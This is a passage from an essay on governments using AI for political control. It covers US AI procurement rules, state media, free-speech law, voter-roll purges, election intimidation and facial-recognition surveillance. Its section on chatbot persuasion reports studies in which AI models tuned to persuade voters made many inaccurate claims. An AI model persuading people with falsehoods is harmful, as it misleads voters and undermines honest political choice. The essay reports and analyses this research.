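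In December 2025, the White House budget office followed with its guidance *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write the two principles into their rules for new contracts and to give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies should also change existing contracts where practicable, according to MeriTalk. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

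In practice the demands are fairly mild. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model. Sellers must explain how they built, trained and modified their models, and military national security systems are exempt. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts.

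The known effects by late 2026 were mostly in procurement paperwork. In May, two months after the deadline, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave the department's contracting officers instructions for applying the principles. It is much harder to tell whether any company made its models more conservative to protect its federal sales, because a company can make that change quietly and describe it as an improvement.

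Supporters of the order can say that any buyer may ask for accurate answers. They can also point to 2024, when Google had to suspend Gemini's pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, including black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Requiring a company to reveal how it has adjusted its model also makes hidden political bias harder to maintain, whichever side it favours.

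The order calls for neutrality, but it names diversity, equity and inclusion as dogma and gives no conservative example of bias. The two parties often disagree about whether a model's answer about racism distorts the facts, and the officials who decide work for the president. A company that wants to keep its contracts will therefore find it safer to lean towards the president's view than to aim for the middle. The next president could keep the order's wording on neutrality and replace the example with a different one.

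The order still leaves companies much freer than the Chinese system does. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse to sell to the government and still offer its model to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that fails the approval test can't lawfully launch its service to the public. That difference would shrink if officials also used their informal power over the release of new models, which they have so far justified on security grounds, to demand changes to the models' political answers.

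### What governments did with broadcasters

State television has a much longer record than AI. In *Who Owns the Media?* (2003), Simeon Djankov and colleagues studied the biggest newspapers and broadcasters in 97 countries. On average, the state controlled about 29% of the newspapers and 60% of the television stations. Countries with more state ownership tended to have a less free press and weaker political rights. The researchers concluded that governments own media more to serve themselves than the public.

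The direction of cause is uncertain, because a dictator may take over the newspapers after destroying political rights. Italy provides a better test, since one broadcaster stayed in state hands while the government changed. Ruben Durante and Brian Knight, in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (2012), found that the change from a centre-left government to Silvio Berlusconi's coalition in 2001 moved news on Italian public television to the right. Some left-leaning viewers partly avoided this shift by switching to a public channel that had stayed on the left.

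Hungary went much further. After 2010, Orbán's government put public television, radio and the state news agency under one organisation, overseen by a council that his party's majority had chosen. In a leaked recording from 2019, an editor told staff that the broadcaster did not support the opposition and that anyone who objected could leave. During the 2022 election campaign, the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television to present his programme.

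The BBC shows that public money doesn't have to produce that result. In November 1956, Prime Minister Anthony Eden defended Britain's war over the Suez Canal in a broadcast. The next day, despite government pressure, the BBC let the opposition leader, Hugh Gaitskell, reply and call for Eden to resign. The BBC has rules that protect its independence, but Hungary's broadcaster had them too, on paper. The BBC also had managers who were willing to displease a prime minister.

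Bias would be harder to detect in a chatbot than in a broadcaster. Anyone can record the evening news and count the minutes each party gets, but a chatbot's answers are private and can differ between users. Researchers can send a chatbot thousands of test questions, as Pan and Xu did, but they will miss any bias that appears only for certain users.

### Government speech and private speech in American law

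Americans who thought a state-owned chatbot was biased would have a weak case in court. The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing other people's views, but it doesn't require the government to be neutral when it speaks. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court let a city keep a Ten Commandments monument in its park and reject a different monument offered by a religious group, because the park's permanent monuments were the city's own speech. Without this rule, a health department that warned people about smoking might have to publish the tobacco industry's reply.

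Private speakers get much more protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), all nine justices agreed that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided the same year, the majority reasoned that a state can't rearrange a social media company's feed to get the balance of opinions it prefers. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the same reasoning covers AI. If it does, a law ordering OpenAI to make ChatGPT more favourable to the president would probably be struck down.

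Quiet government pressure is harder to challenge in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that pressure from the Biden administration had led companies to restrict their posts. The Supreme Court rejected the case without ruling on whether the pressure was legal, because the users couldn't show that officials had caused the restrictions or were likely to cause more. Anyone who suspected that a phone call from the White House had changed a chatbot's answers would face the same difficulty.

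The "woke AI" order falls between government speech and pressure on private speakers. A government can decide what it buys for its own staff, just as it can decide what its own leaflets say. But in a 2013 case about funding for groups that fight AIDS, the US Supreme Court held that the government can't use a grant to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for. By that logic, officials could probably ask for a special version of a model for federal workers, but they couldn't make a contract depend on how the company's public chatbot talks about race.

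To decide whether the output of a chatbot that the government owned outright was government speech, a court would probably look at the history of that kind of speech, whom the public thinks is speaking and how closely officials control the content. The Supreme Court used those tests in *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), when it found that flags raised by private groups outside Boston's city hall weren't government speech. An official federal chatbot whose answers officials had shaped would probably count as government speech, but a model trained by an independent public university might not. In either case, users' questions would still be their own speech, so the government couldn't punish them for asking.

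The law is less clear when the government owns part of a company. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Court treated the rail company Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes because the government had created it by a special law, to serve public goals, and had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. OpenAI with a 5% federal stake would clearly not meet that test. It probably would not meet it even under the Sanders bill, which would give the public exactly half of the votes. The company would then keep its rights against the government, but its half-owner could influence its chatbot from inside the boardroom, where a court would find coercion much harder to identify.

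Other laws would limit an official chatbot somewhat. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2005 its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Education Department had broken this rule by paying the commentator Armstrong Williams to promote its schools policy. But the auditor can only report violations and cannot make an agency change what it tells the public.

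## How a government could use AI to interfere in elections

A slanted chatbot matters most just before people vote. But a government can also try to stay in power without changing anyone's mind, by striking its opponents' supporters off the electoral roll or frightening the candidates and officials in its way. Politicians did both long before AI existed, so the question is how much control of AI development would add to the powers of office.

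Researchers have tested AI persuasion in very large experiments but have found little evidence that it has decided a real election. In 2026 the American government tried to screen voters and put pressure on election officials, but as far as outsiders know, it used databases, subpoenas and threatening letters rather than AI.

### How well chatbots persuade

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans to chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They instructed the model to be respectful, keep to the facts and adapt its case to each person's views. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that after three rounds of messages, support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and roughly a third of that increase remained a month later. They put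 the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

A shift of 3 points on a scale of support for Trump doesn't mean that 3% of people switched sides, because somebody who moves from 20 to 23 will still vote for Harris.

Lin's team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. It ran another on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the shift reached double digits, probably because few people had firm views on psychedelics. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A government that wanted to cheat would leave out the warning, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that such a warning makes a chatbot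 less persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, appeared in *Science* the same month. In it, 76,977 people in Britain discussed politics with one of 19 models, on 707 issues in all. They rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average shift was 9.4 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept about 40% of the shift.

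The researchers then measured what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, adjusted differently after the main training | 3.5 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
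| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.4 |

A government could build a persuasive chatbot without a bigger model than everyone else's if it had influence over the inexpensive adjustments made after the main training. Its opponents could do the same. Picking the best of several replies made a small, free model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so no state could easily keep the technique to itself.

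Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% without that instruction. A model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had started out opposed, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. It looks as if people respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make facts up.

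### Newer models and longer follow-ups

Those experiments stopped at models from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later ones on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised the share who supported cheaper college tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, whereas the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven exchanges, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time.

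Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours, but AI was still more persuasive by 4.6 points. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it was only as persuasive as the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had got wrong.

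In September 2026 the team contacted the same people again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation in January would therefore do very little for a candidate in November. A government assistant that people consulted every week could keep renewing the effect, though nobody has tested that.

All of this concerns opinions, but elections depend on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The models that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed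 with the petition. This suggests that a ruling party could use AI to get its own supporters to vote and leave the other side's alone, which would be less conspicuous than trying to convert people. Voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, however, so the effect on turnout would probably be smaller.

### From paid volunteers to real voters

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that people worry too much about AI in elections. They note that AI didn't disrupt the many elections of 2024 as forecasters had feared. They say mass persuasion is hard because most people pay little attention to politics, already have loyalties and rely on sources they know. A campaign that uses AI to produce a thousand times as many messages won't necessarily get more people to read them.

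Studies of real campaigns support them. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on door-knocking, phone calls and mail in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice was zero. Kalla is also one of the researchers who found that chatbots now persuade people more than campaign videos do, but nearly every AI experiment has paid people to sit through the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would sustain such a discussion in ordinary life.

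This is a good argument about campaigns, which have to compete for attention. It works less well for a state assistant, which would already have the attention of people who came to renew a passport or ask about a pension. Some of them would also ask it how to vote, or what a party's tax plan would cost them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million people vote, 20% of them consult the state AI assistant about the election, and 1% of those switch to the candidate it favors because of it. Each of these 20,000 people takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap between the candidates moves by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. That is larger than Joe Biden's 2020 margins in Georgia (about 0.2 points) and Arizona (about 0.3). The 1% is a guess, and if the true figure were a tenth of that, the gap would move by only 0.04 points, too little to affect the result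 of almost any election.

If the opposition also has a chatbot, and it reaches 15% of voters and persuades 1% of them to switch the other way, the gap moves by 0.4 minus 0.3, or 0.1 points. If both chatbots reached the same number of voters, the gap wouldn't move. Rival chatbots largely offset each other, however persuasive they are, but a government with a monopoly would have no rival to offset its effect.

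Having several private chatbots provides this protection only if officials can't press them all to favour the same side. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues write that even when both sides in a contest can use the best AI, whoever builds it can tilt the result by deciding which positions it will argue for. Chinese models that criticise a government's failings but won't help plan a rally already do something like this.

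Control over AI development would give a ruling party two advantages that an ordinary campaign can't get, which are influence over the default answers of a widely used assistant and access to records of what people told it. In one study, researchers trained a model to pick persuasive replies using 56,283 conversations in which they knew whether the person had changed their mind. A national assistant could collect that many in an afternoon if it ended each chat with a short survey presented as a request for feedback.

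Governments have already misused data in this way without AI. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the Hungarian government had sent the ruling party's campaign messages to people who had registered for COVID-19 vaccines, using contact details from their registrations that no other party had.

### SAVE and the American electoral rolls

In 2024 Simon, Altay and Keegan McBride argued that fear of AI was distracting people from older threats to elections, such as stopping eligible people from voting. In 2026 the Trump administration was in court over a computer system that critics said was blocking eligible voters.

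The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the system, which is called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). SAVE is a database lookup tool, far simpler than a frontier model. It takes a name, a date of birth and an identifying number, looks for a match in government databases, and reports what the records show about that person's citizenship.

For about 40 years, officials used the SAVE data system to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 DHS connected it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload their entire voter rolls at once, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). By 22 June 2026, 25 states had run more than 68 million registrations through it. DHS's *Preventing Alien Voting* (2026) reports that these checks found over 400,000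 dead people and over 28,000 noncitizens "who illegally registered to vote". But in a court filing, the government called a nearly identical number of people only "potential" noncitizens. Both figures are about 0.04% of the registrations checked.

The Justice Department says it needs full voter files to check whether states keep accurate rolls, which two federal laws require them to do. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, and the United States has never had a complete list of its citizens. The administration also argues that each illegal vote dilutes a legal one and that voters will lose confidence in the results if nobody checks. Hans von Spakovsky, a conservative legal analyst, told Fox News in *Why DOJ is caught up in two dozen court fights* that Democratic-led states had no interest in comparing their rolls with DHS's data.

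Some noncitizens are on the voter rolls. A software error in New Jersey registered roughly 6,600 people who had said they weren't citizens, and fewer than 400 of them voted, according to Freedom Bunker's *One Noncitizen Voted 16 Times* (2026). The article, which relies on records that the Republican National Committee obtained, also describes a noncitizen in Arizona who had voted 16 times since 1990. Cases like these justify some checking, but they are far fewer than the fraud Trump alleges would require, and the New Jersey registrations resulted from the state's own mistake.

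Federal records don't always show that someone has become a citizen. For example, an immigrant who got a Social Security number on a work visa and was naturalised ten years later may still be listed as a non-citizen. Advocacy groups also say that SAVE's immigration data can be out of date, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge blocks Trump's use of revamped immigration database for voter checks*.

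Texas ran all 18 million of its voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 of them. County officials gave each one 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed anybody who didn't answer in time. The state later found that about 20% were citizens and put them back on the roll, Texas Public Radio reported. The state referred 117 people for investigation of possible illegal voting.

The true share of mistakes must be at least 20%, and it could be much higher, because a citizen who was abroad or threw the letter away would have lost their registration without being counted as an error.

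### Why most of the flags can be wrong

A check for ineligible voters can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 200 of a million registered voters are ineligible, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of eligible voters would flag 180 ineligible voters and about 1,000 eligible ones.

- Correct flags: 90% of 200, which is 180.
- Wrong flags: 0.1% of 999,800, which is about 1,000.

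Only about 15% of the people on the resulting list are ineligible, although the check gave the right answer for 99.9% of the roll. Eligible voters outnumber ineligible ones by about 5,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many wrong flags. With these numbers, most flags are wrong once the check misjudges more than one eligible voter in about 5,500.

In Texas, SAVE flagged about 150 people per million, far fewer than the 1,180 in the illustration, so its false-alarm rate must have been much lower than 0.1%. But the lists that federal officials later put together for states that wouldn't share their full data were far less accurate.

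In July 2026 DHS announced that more than 250,000 noncitizens were on the voter rolls in California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. It told those states in letters that the figure was preliminary and that about 118,000 people matched a noncitizen's name, birth date, address and Social Security number, according to NPR's *Trump's noncitizen voter data remains a mystery*. By mid-October the claim for California had become a list of 20,000 "likely" noncitizens. Analysts at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw that list just before the election and found that 42% of the names weren't on the state's current roll, according to *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026). One county's list included people with birth dates in the future, such as 2044.

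California and Nevada had asked DHS whether it used AI to produce the July figures. DHS didn't explain its method to NPR, so nobody outside the government could tell whether the errors came from a model, a data broker or careless matching.

### What the courts did

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June | District court, Washington, DC | Blocked the expanded SAVE |
| September | Supreme Court | Allowed it to run again while the case continues |
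| 9 October | District court, Washington, DC | Struck down the Justice Department's policy of collecting full voter rolls, checking them for noncitizens and urging states to remove names |
| 2 November | District court, Washington, DC | Temporarily barred federal agencies from sending states lists of suspected noncitizens or asking them to set those people's ballots aside |

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, whom Biden appointed, issued the June and October decisions. In June she ruled that Congress had barred the government from pooling Americans' personal data in this way, and that the agencies had used citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable" (AP's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026)). A DHS lawyer replied that the left was fighting hard "to stop us from solving problems they insist do not exist".

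The Supreme Court's majority reasoned that the June order stopped officials from checking individual voters, which federal law allows even just before an election. It didn't declare SAVE lawful. The three liberal justices dissented. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had ignored the risk to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registrations or have to prove their citizenship before voting.

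The October case concerned federal power as well as accuracy. Sooknanan called the policy "the federal government's attempt to decide who gets to vote", a decision that the Constitution and Congress leave to the states (CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*). Eighteen states had handed over everything the Justice Department asked for. The department had sued most of the others and lost at least 23 times, once before a judge appointed by Trump. It has appealed against the October ruling.

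SAVE seems to have made little difference to the November vote. A 1993 law bars states from "systematically" removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, and half of that period had passed by the time the Supreme Court ruled. Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) called the effect minimal, and News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found no purge large enough to matter much. Democrats won control of Congress. Any citizens who lost their registration earlier in the year were still harmed, but nobody can say how many there were because, according to the groups that sued, the government never published SAVE's error rate.

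Voters' main protection was a statutory ban on purging the rolls within 90 days of an election, and it may not last. An appeals court held in 2014 that the ban stopped Florida from using SAVE to purge its rolls. Ten years later, the Supreme Court let Virginia restart a removal programme days before an election (Sneed, 2026, *Trump and GOP push for aggressive voter roll purges*). Republicans argue that the ban was never meant to cover people who had no right to register. The Supreme Court is due to hear that argument on 8 December, in a case from Arizona. If it agrees, a future administration could send out a list like California's in the last week of a campaign, when a wrongly accused citizen would have no time to find a birth certificate.

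### What better AI would add to a purge

In the SAVE case, the administration needed only the ordinary powers of office. It had the databases, friendly states had the voter rolls, and matching the two was a simple computing task, so owning an AI company would have added almost nothing.

That could change because of the distinction the Supreme Court relied on. Federal law treats a mass purge before an election differently from an inquiry into one voter, and until now the two have looked very different because each inquiry takes an official's time. If a proper inquiry takes two hours, investigating 100,000 voters would take about 100 people a year. AI agents could write 100,000 separate case files in a few days, each with its own evidence and reasoning, and a government could then claim that it had not carried out a systematic purge. Judges might reject that claim, but they would have to do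 so in the weeks before a vote.

Better AI could make checks of voters' citizenship fairer. A model that could read old naturalisation papers, or detect that two people share a name, could clear thousands of citizens before anyone sent them a letter questioning their eligibility. But whoever controls the model decides how to treat doubtful cases. Officials could require near-certainty before flagging a voter in one county and accept a loose match in another.

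To favour one party in this way, a government needs to know how people lean politically. The Justice Department asked states for records that included party affiliation and voting history, along with Social Security numbers, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s DOJ is building a voter purge machine* (2025). Immigration and Customs Enforcement, an agency of DHS, later looked for companies that could compile voter rolls and voting histories from all 50 states (NPR's *The Trump administration still aims to make state citizenship lists*). Many states already give campaigns much of this information, so asking for it isn't proof of a plan to purge opponents. But a later government with such a plan might find the data already collected. Pooled records can also be used for surveillance of critics.

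A government that runs its own AI laboratory would mainly gain secrecy, because no outside supplier would see its instructions to the model. If the model used a looser standard for removing voters from the rolls in some neighbourhoods, the only sign might be a slightly odd pattern in the removals, which someone would have to look for.

### Threats against election officials and opponents

Thousands of counties and towns run American elections, which makes it hard for anyone in Washington to change the result. But many of the officials in charge work for local governments with small budgets, and a subpoena can frighten them.

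In January 2026 the FBI seized ballots from the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in April at least three Texas counties received DHS subpoenas for the records of individual voters, or heard that they soon would. In July the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, threatened prison for state officials who "choose not to participate in securing the elections". In October the Justice Department wrote to every county in California to warn that anyone who knowingly counted the ballots of people on federal lists risked becoming an accomplice to a crime. Trump added online that they would "all go to jail for a long period of time". Several counties then received grand jury subpoenas for records, including those showing how they had responded to the department's demands.

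On those lists, 42% of the names weren't on California's voter roll. A county official could obey and perhaps throw out citizens' ballots, or refuse and worry that they might need a criminal lawyer.

The courts gave officials some protection, but it came late and was briefly withdrawn. They refused to make California set the disputed ballots aside. On 30 October a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the Justice Department to stop threatening officials with prosecution. Three appeals judges lifted that order on 2 November, the day before the election, according to Reuters' *Judge blocks Trump administration from pressuring states over non-citizen voting*. Libnanews' *Midterms* reported that a majority of the full appeals court cancelled their decision the same day, restoring the judge's order. Officials who checked the news only that morning could have wrongly believed that the order no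 longer applied.

The department dropped its California lawsuit after the vote, but hadn't withdrawn the subpoenas by mid-November, Joffe-Block reported. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigations would continue regardless of the election results.

None of these threats needed AI either, but there were few of them, which limited the harm. AI can read every email that every county clerk has sent, which prosecutors can't, and given enough emails it will nearly always find something, such as a missed deadline or a careless joke about a candidate. A government could then choose a target first and find a reason to investigate afterwards. It could do the same to donors and opposition candidates, as Nixon's White House wanted the IRS to do in 1972, without needing an official like Johnnie Walters to agree.

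In Venezuela, a simple list of names was enough to harm the government's opponents. In 2003 and 2004, millions of Venezuelans signed petitions for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez. Their names became public, and his supporters put them into a searchable database called Maisanta, which spread through government offices. *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), by the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues, matched the list to household surveys and found that after its release the signers' earnings fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points, compared with other voters. Maisanta could only record who had signed, but an AI model could use social media posts to guess who else opposed the government, and some of its guesses would be wrong.

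Control of AI development would also let a ruling party keep the best models to itself during a campaign, an advantage that the ordinary powers of office don't provide. A security review that delayed the models' public release until after the election would be enough, without a ban on the opposition using them.

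## Surveillance, policing and the loss of civil rights

Secret police used to need an enormous staff. In 1989 East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants for a population of about 16 million. They opened letters, tapped telephones and filled miles of shelves with files. They still missed most of what East Germans said to one another, because someone had to read every letter and listen to every call.

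Computers made it easy to collect data about people long before AI could help read it. A modern government can get camera footage, card payments, text messages and tax records on most of its citizens, but until recently it had too few staff to look through them without some reason to. That shortage protected people who had never attracted attention. AI removes much of it. It can match a face against millions of photographs, copy number plates from video, transcribe phone calls, and summarise ten years of one person's records in a paragraph.

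### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six state AI systems, including American number-plate cameras and the platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. It says that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, but it gives no prices.

Suppose each of 340 million Americans writes 1,000 words of messages a day. A clerk who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in eight hours, which costs $240 at $30 an hour. An AI model can read about 750,000 words for $1.

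| | Human readers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Needed each day | 2.8 million clerks | 453 billion tokens |
| Cost per day | $680 million | $453,000 |
| Cost per year | About $250 billion | About $165 million |

Doing the work with human clerks would take nearly as many people as the whole federal government employs. Using AI costs about 1/1,500 as much, and would still cost less than 1% as much if the price per token were ten times higher.

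Staff then have to check the model's flags. A model that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day would produce 340,000 false alarms daily. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 7,000 full-time staff and cost about $620 million a year, nearly four times as much as the AI. An agency could avoid that cost by acting on the flags without checking them.

### Protests and police purchases in China

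The best evidence that repression and AI development reinforce each other comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies signed about 28,000 of the matching contracts. The researchers also counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020. They followed each prefecture, an area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings, quarter by quarter.

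When unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter. A tense prefecture might have bought more anyway, so the economists also used the weather to estimate the effect of unrest. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a prefecture affects whether people protest there, but it shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

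The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, weather that usually encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect, and where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, it had about half its usual effect. Cameras without the AI made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals. The estimate of a quarter is uncertain because in two of the four versions of the calculation it was statistically significant only by a loose standard. The amount of AI each police force already owned also wasn't random, so other differences between places may explain part of the result.

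Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some of the only direct evidence that AI lets a ruler control people with fewer staff, though it doesn't show that the remaining officers became less able to refuse orders.

The companies benefited too. After its first contract with a security agency in a prefecture with a lot of recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of almost 49%. Some were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression therefore helped improve AI, which could make later repression easier. Beraja and his co-authors don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry.

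In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China in years of unrest, and their institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. Mature democracies showed neither pattern. In an article for the Taipei Times (2024), three of the economists warned against concluding that the AI caused the deterioration. They think governments that want more control both buy surveillance tools and rig elections. They saw a similar but less certain pattern in imports from the United States.

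An AI industry may also help an autocrat manage his own allies. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview that Fortune republished, Arizona State University political scientist José Kaire describes his research on dictatorships that opened up their economies (Kaire, 2026). Many became more repressive, because party and army insiders feared new rivals and the leader attacked the opposition to reassure them. Kaire suspects that AI could let a leader rely less on those insiders. In China, Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of a new science and technology commission, while the state promotes AI companies that share his priorities and disciplines independent entrepreneurs. If those companies create a new elite that owes its success to Xi, he will depend less on the old one. Kaire says nobody knows yet how far this goes, and his book didn't test it.

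### Face scans on American streets

In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An agent photographs someone, and the app looks for similar faces among stored photographs, then shows a name, a date of birth and any deportation order. According to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian summary of Guardian reporting, the app searches about 200 million photographs, and even US citizens have no right to refuse a scan. Illinois and Chicago sued over the app in January 2026 and said agents had used it more than 100,000 times.

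A search that large needs very high accuracy. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in 10 million comparisons, a search of 200 million photographs would turn up about 20 wrong people. For only one in every 100 searches to produce a wrong match, the error rate would have to be about one in 20 billion. DHS says it sets a high threshold for a match, searches only limited immigration databases and respects constitutional rights. But it hasn't published an error rate, according to Mother Jones' *A knock on the window and a glimpse of America's surveillance future* (2026). If 1% of the 100,000 scans were wrong, that would be 1,000 mistakes.

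Mother Jones interviewed Abdikafi Abdullahi, a Somali American who became a citizen in 2016. About a dozen agents surrounded his car at Minneapolis airport in January 2026 and demanded proof of citizenship. He says the agents' app misidentified him as someone called Ali. The agents tried again but could not identify him, and a crowd was filming by the time they left.

The app can also clear people, though in one Chicago case agents detained a citizen in order to scan him. They handcuffed 23-year-old Jesus Gutiérrez in their car, although he told them he was a citizen, and believed him only after an accurate scan of his face. They drove him around for about an hour before letting him go, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*.

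Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes testimony about Elite, an app that shows agents a map of people with an "immigration nexus". That could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, even by somebody who had since become a citizen. A witness said that Elite's leads were generally "not accurate". Agents used such tools to choose where to look for people, and one team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. When agents scanned the woman who became the lead plaintiff, Mobile Fortify returned a "similar person", and the officer wasn't sure it was her. They arrested her even though a second search returned somebody else.

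In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction against ICE's practices in Oregon. He found that agents had probably broken the law by arresting people without a warrant and without considering whether each person was likely to escape before agents could get one. Even a perfect app would not have fixed this, because it can't predict whether someone will flee. "Due process calls for those who have great power to exercise great restraint," Kasubhai said, as Carnahan reported for Fox News. A government lawyer apologised to one of the people arrested. In April the government appealed the ruling in *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* (Yoder, 2026).

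The officer in Oregon was unsure, but a coalition of groups that oppose ICE's methods makes the more serious accusation that ICE officials have treated a match as a definitive finding about citizenship. It says an agent could disregard a birth certificate if it conflicted with the app's result (Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*).

**Discrimination.** Face recognition can discriminate by making more mistakes about some groups than others. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others, though some of the most accurate showed no measurable gap when searching a database. Better software can reduce this problem, but agents would still use even an error-free app mostly on people who look or sound foreign to them. An agent told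 Abdullahi, "I can hear you don't have the same accent as me." In September 2025 the Supreme Court lifted an order that had barred agents in Los Angeles from stopping people solely because of their race, language, location or type of work.

Surveillance can also discourage people from watching the government. Observers of ICE operations in Maine sued the government, and the court records show how information that ICE keeps on people can reach the system that screens travellers at the border (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). Someone who films an arrest may reasonably wonder whether doing so will cause them trouble at an airport years later.

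### Arrests, benefits and visas

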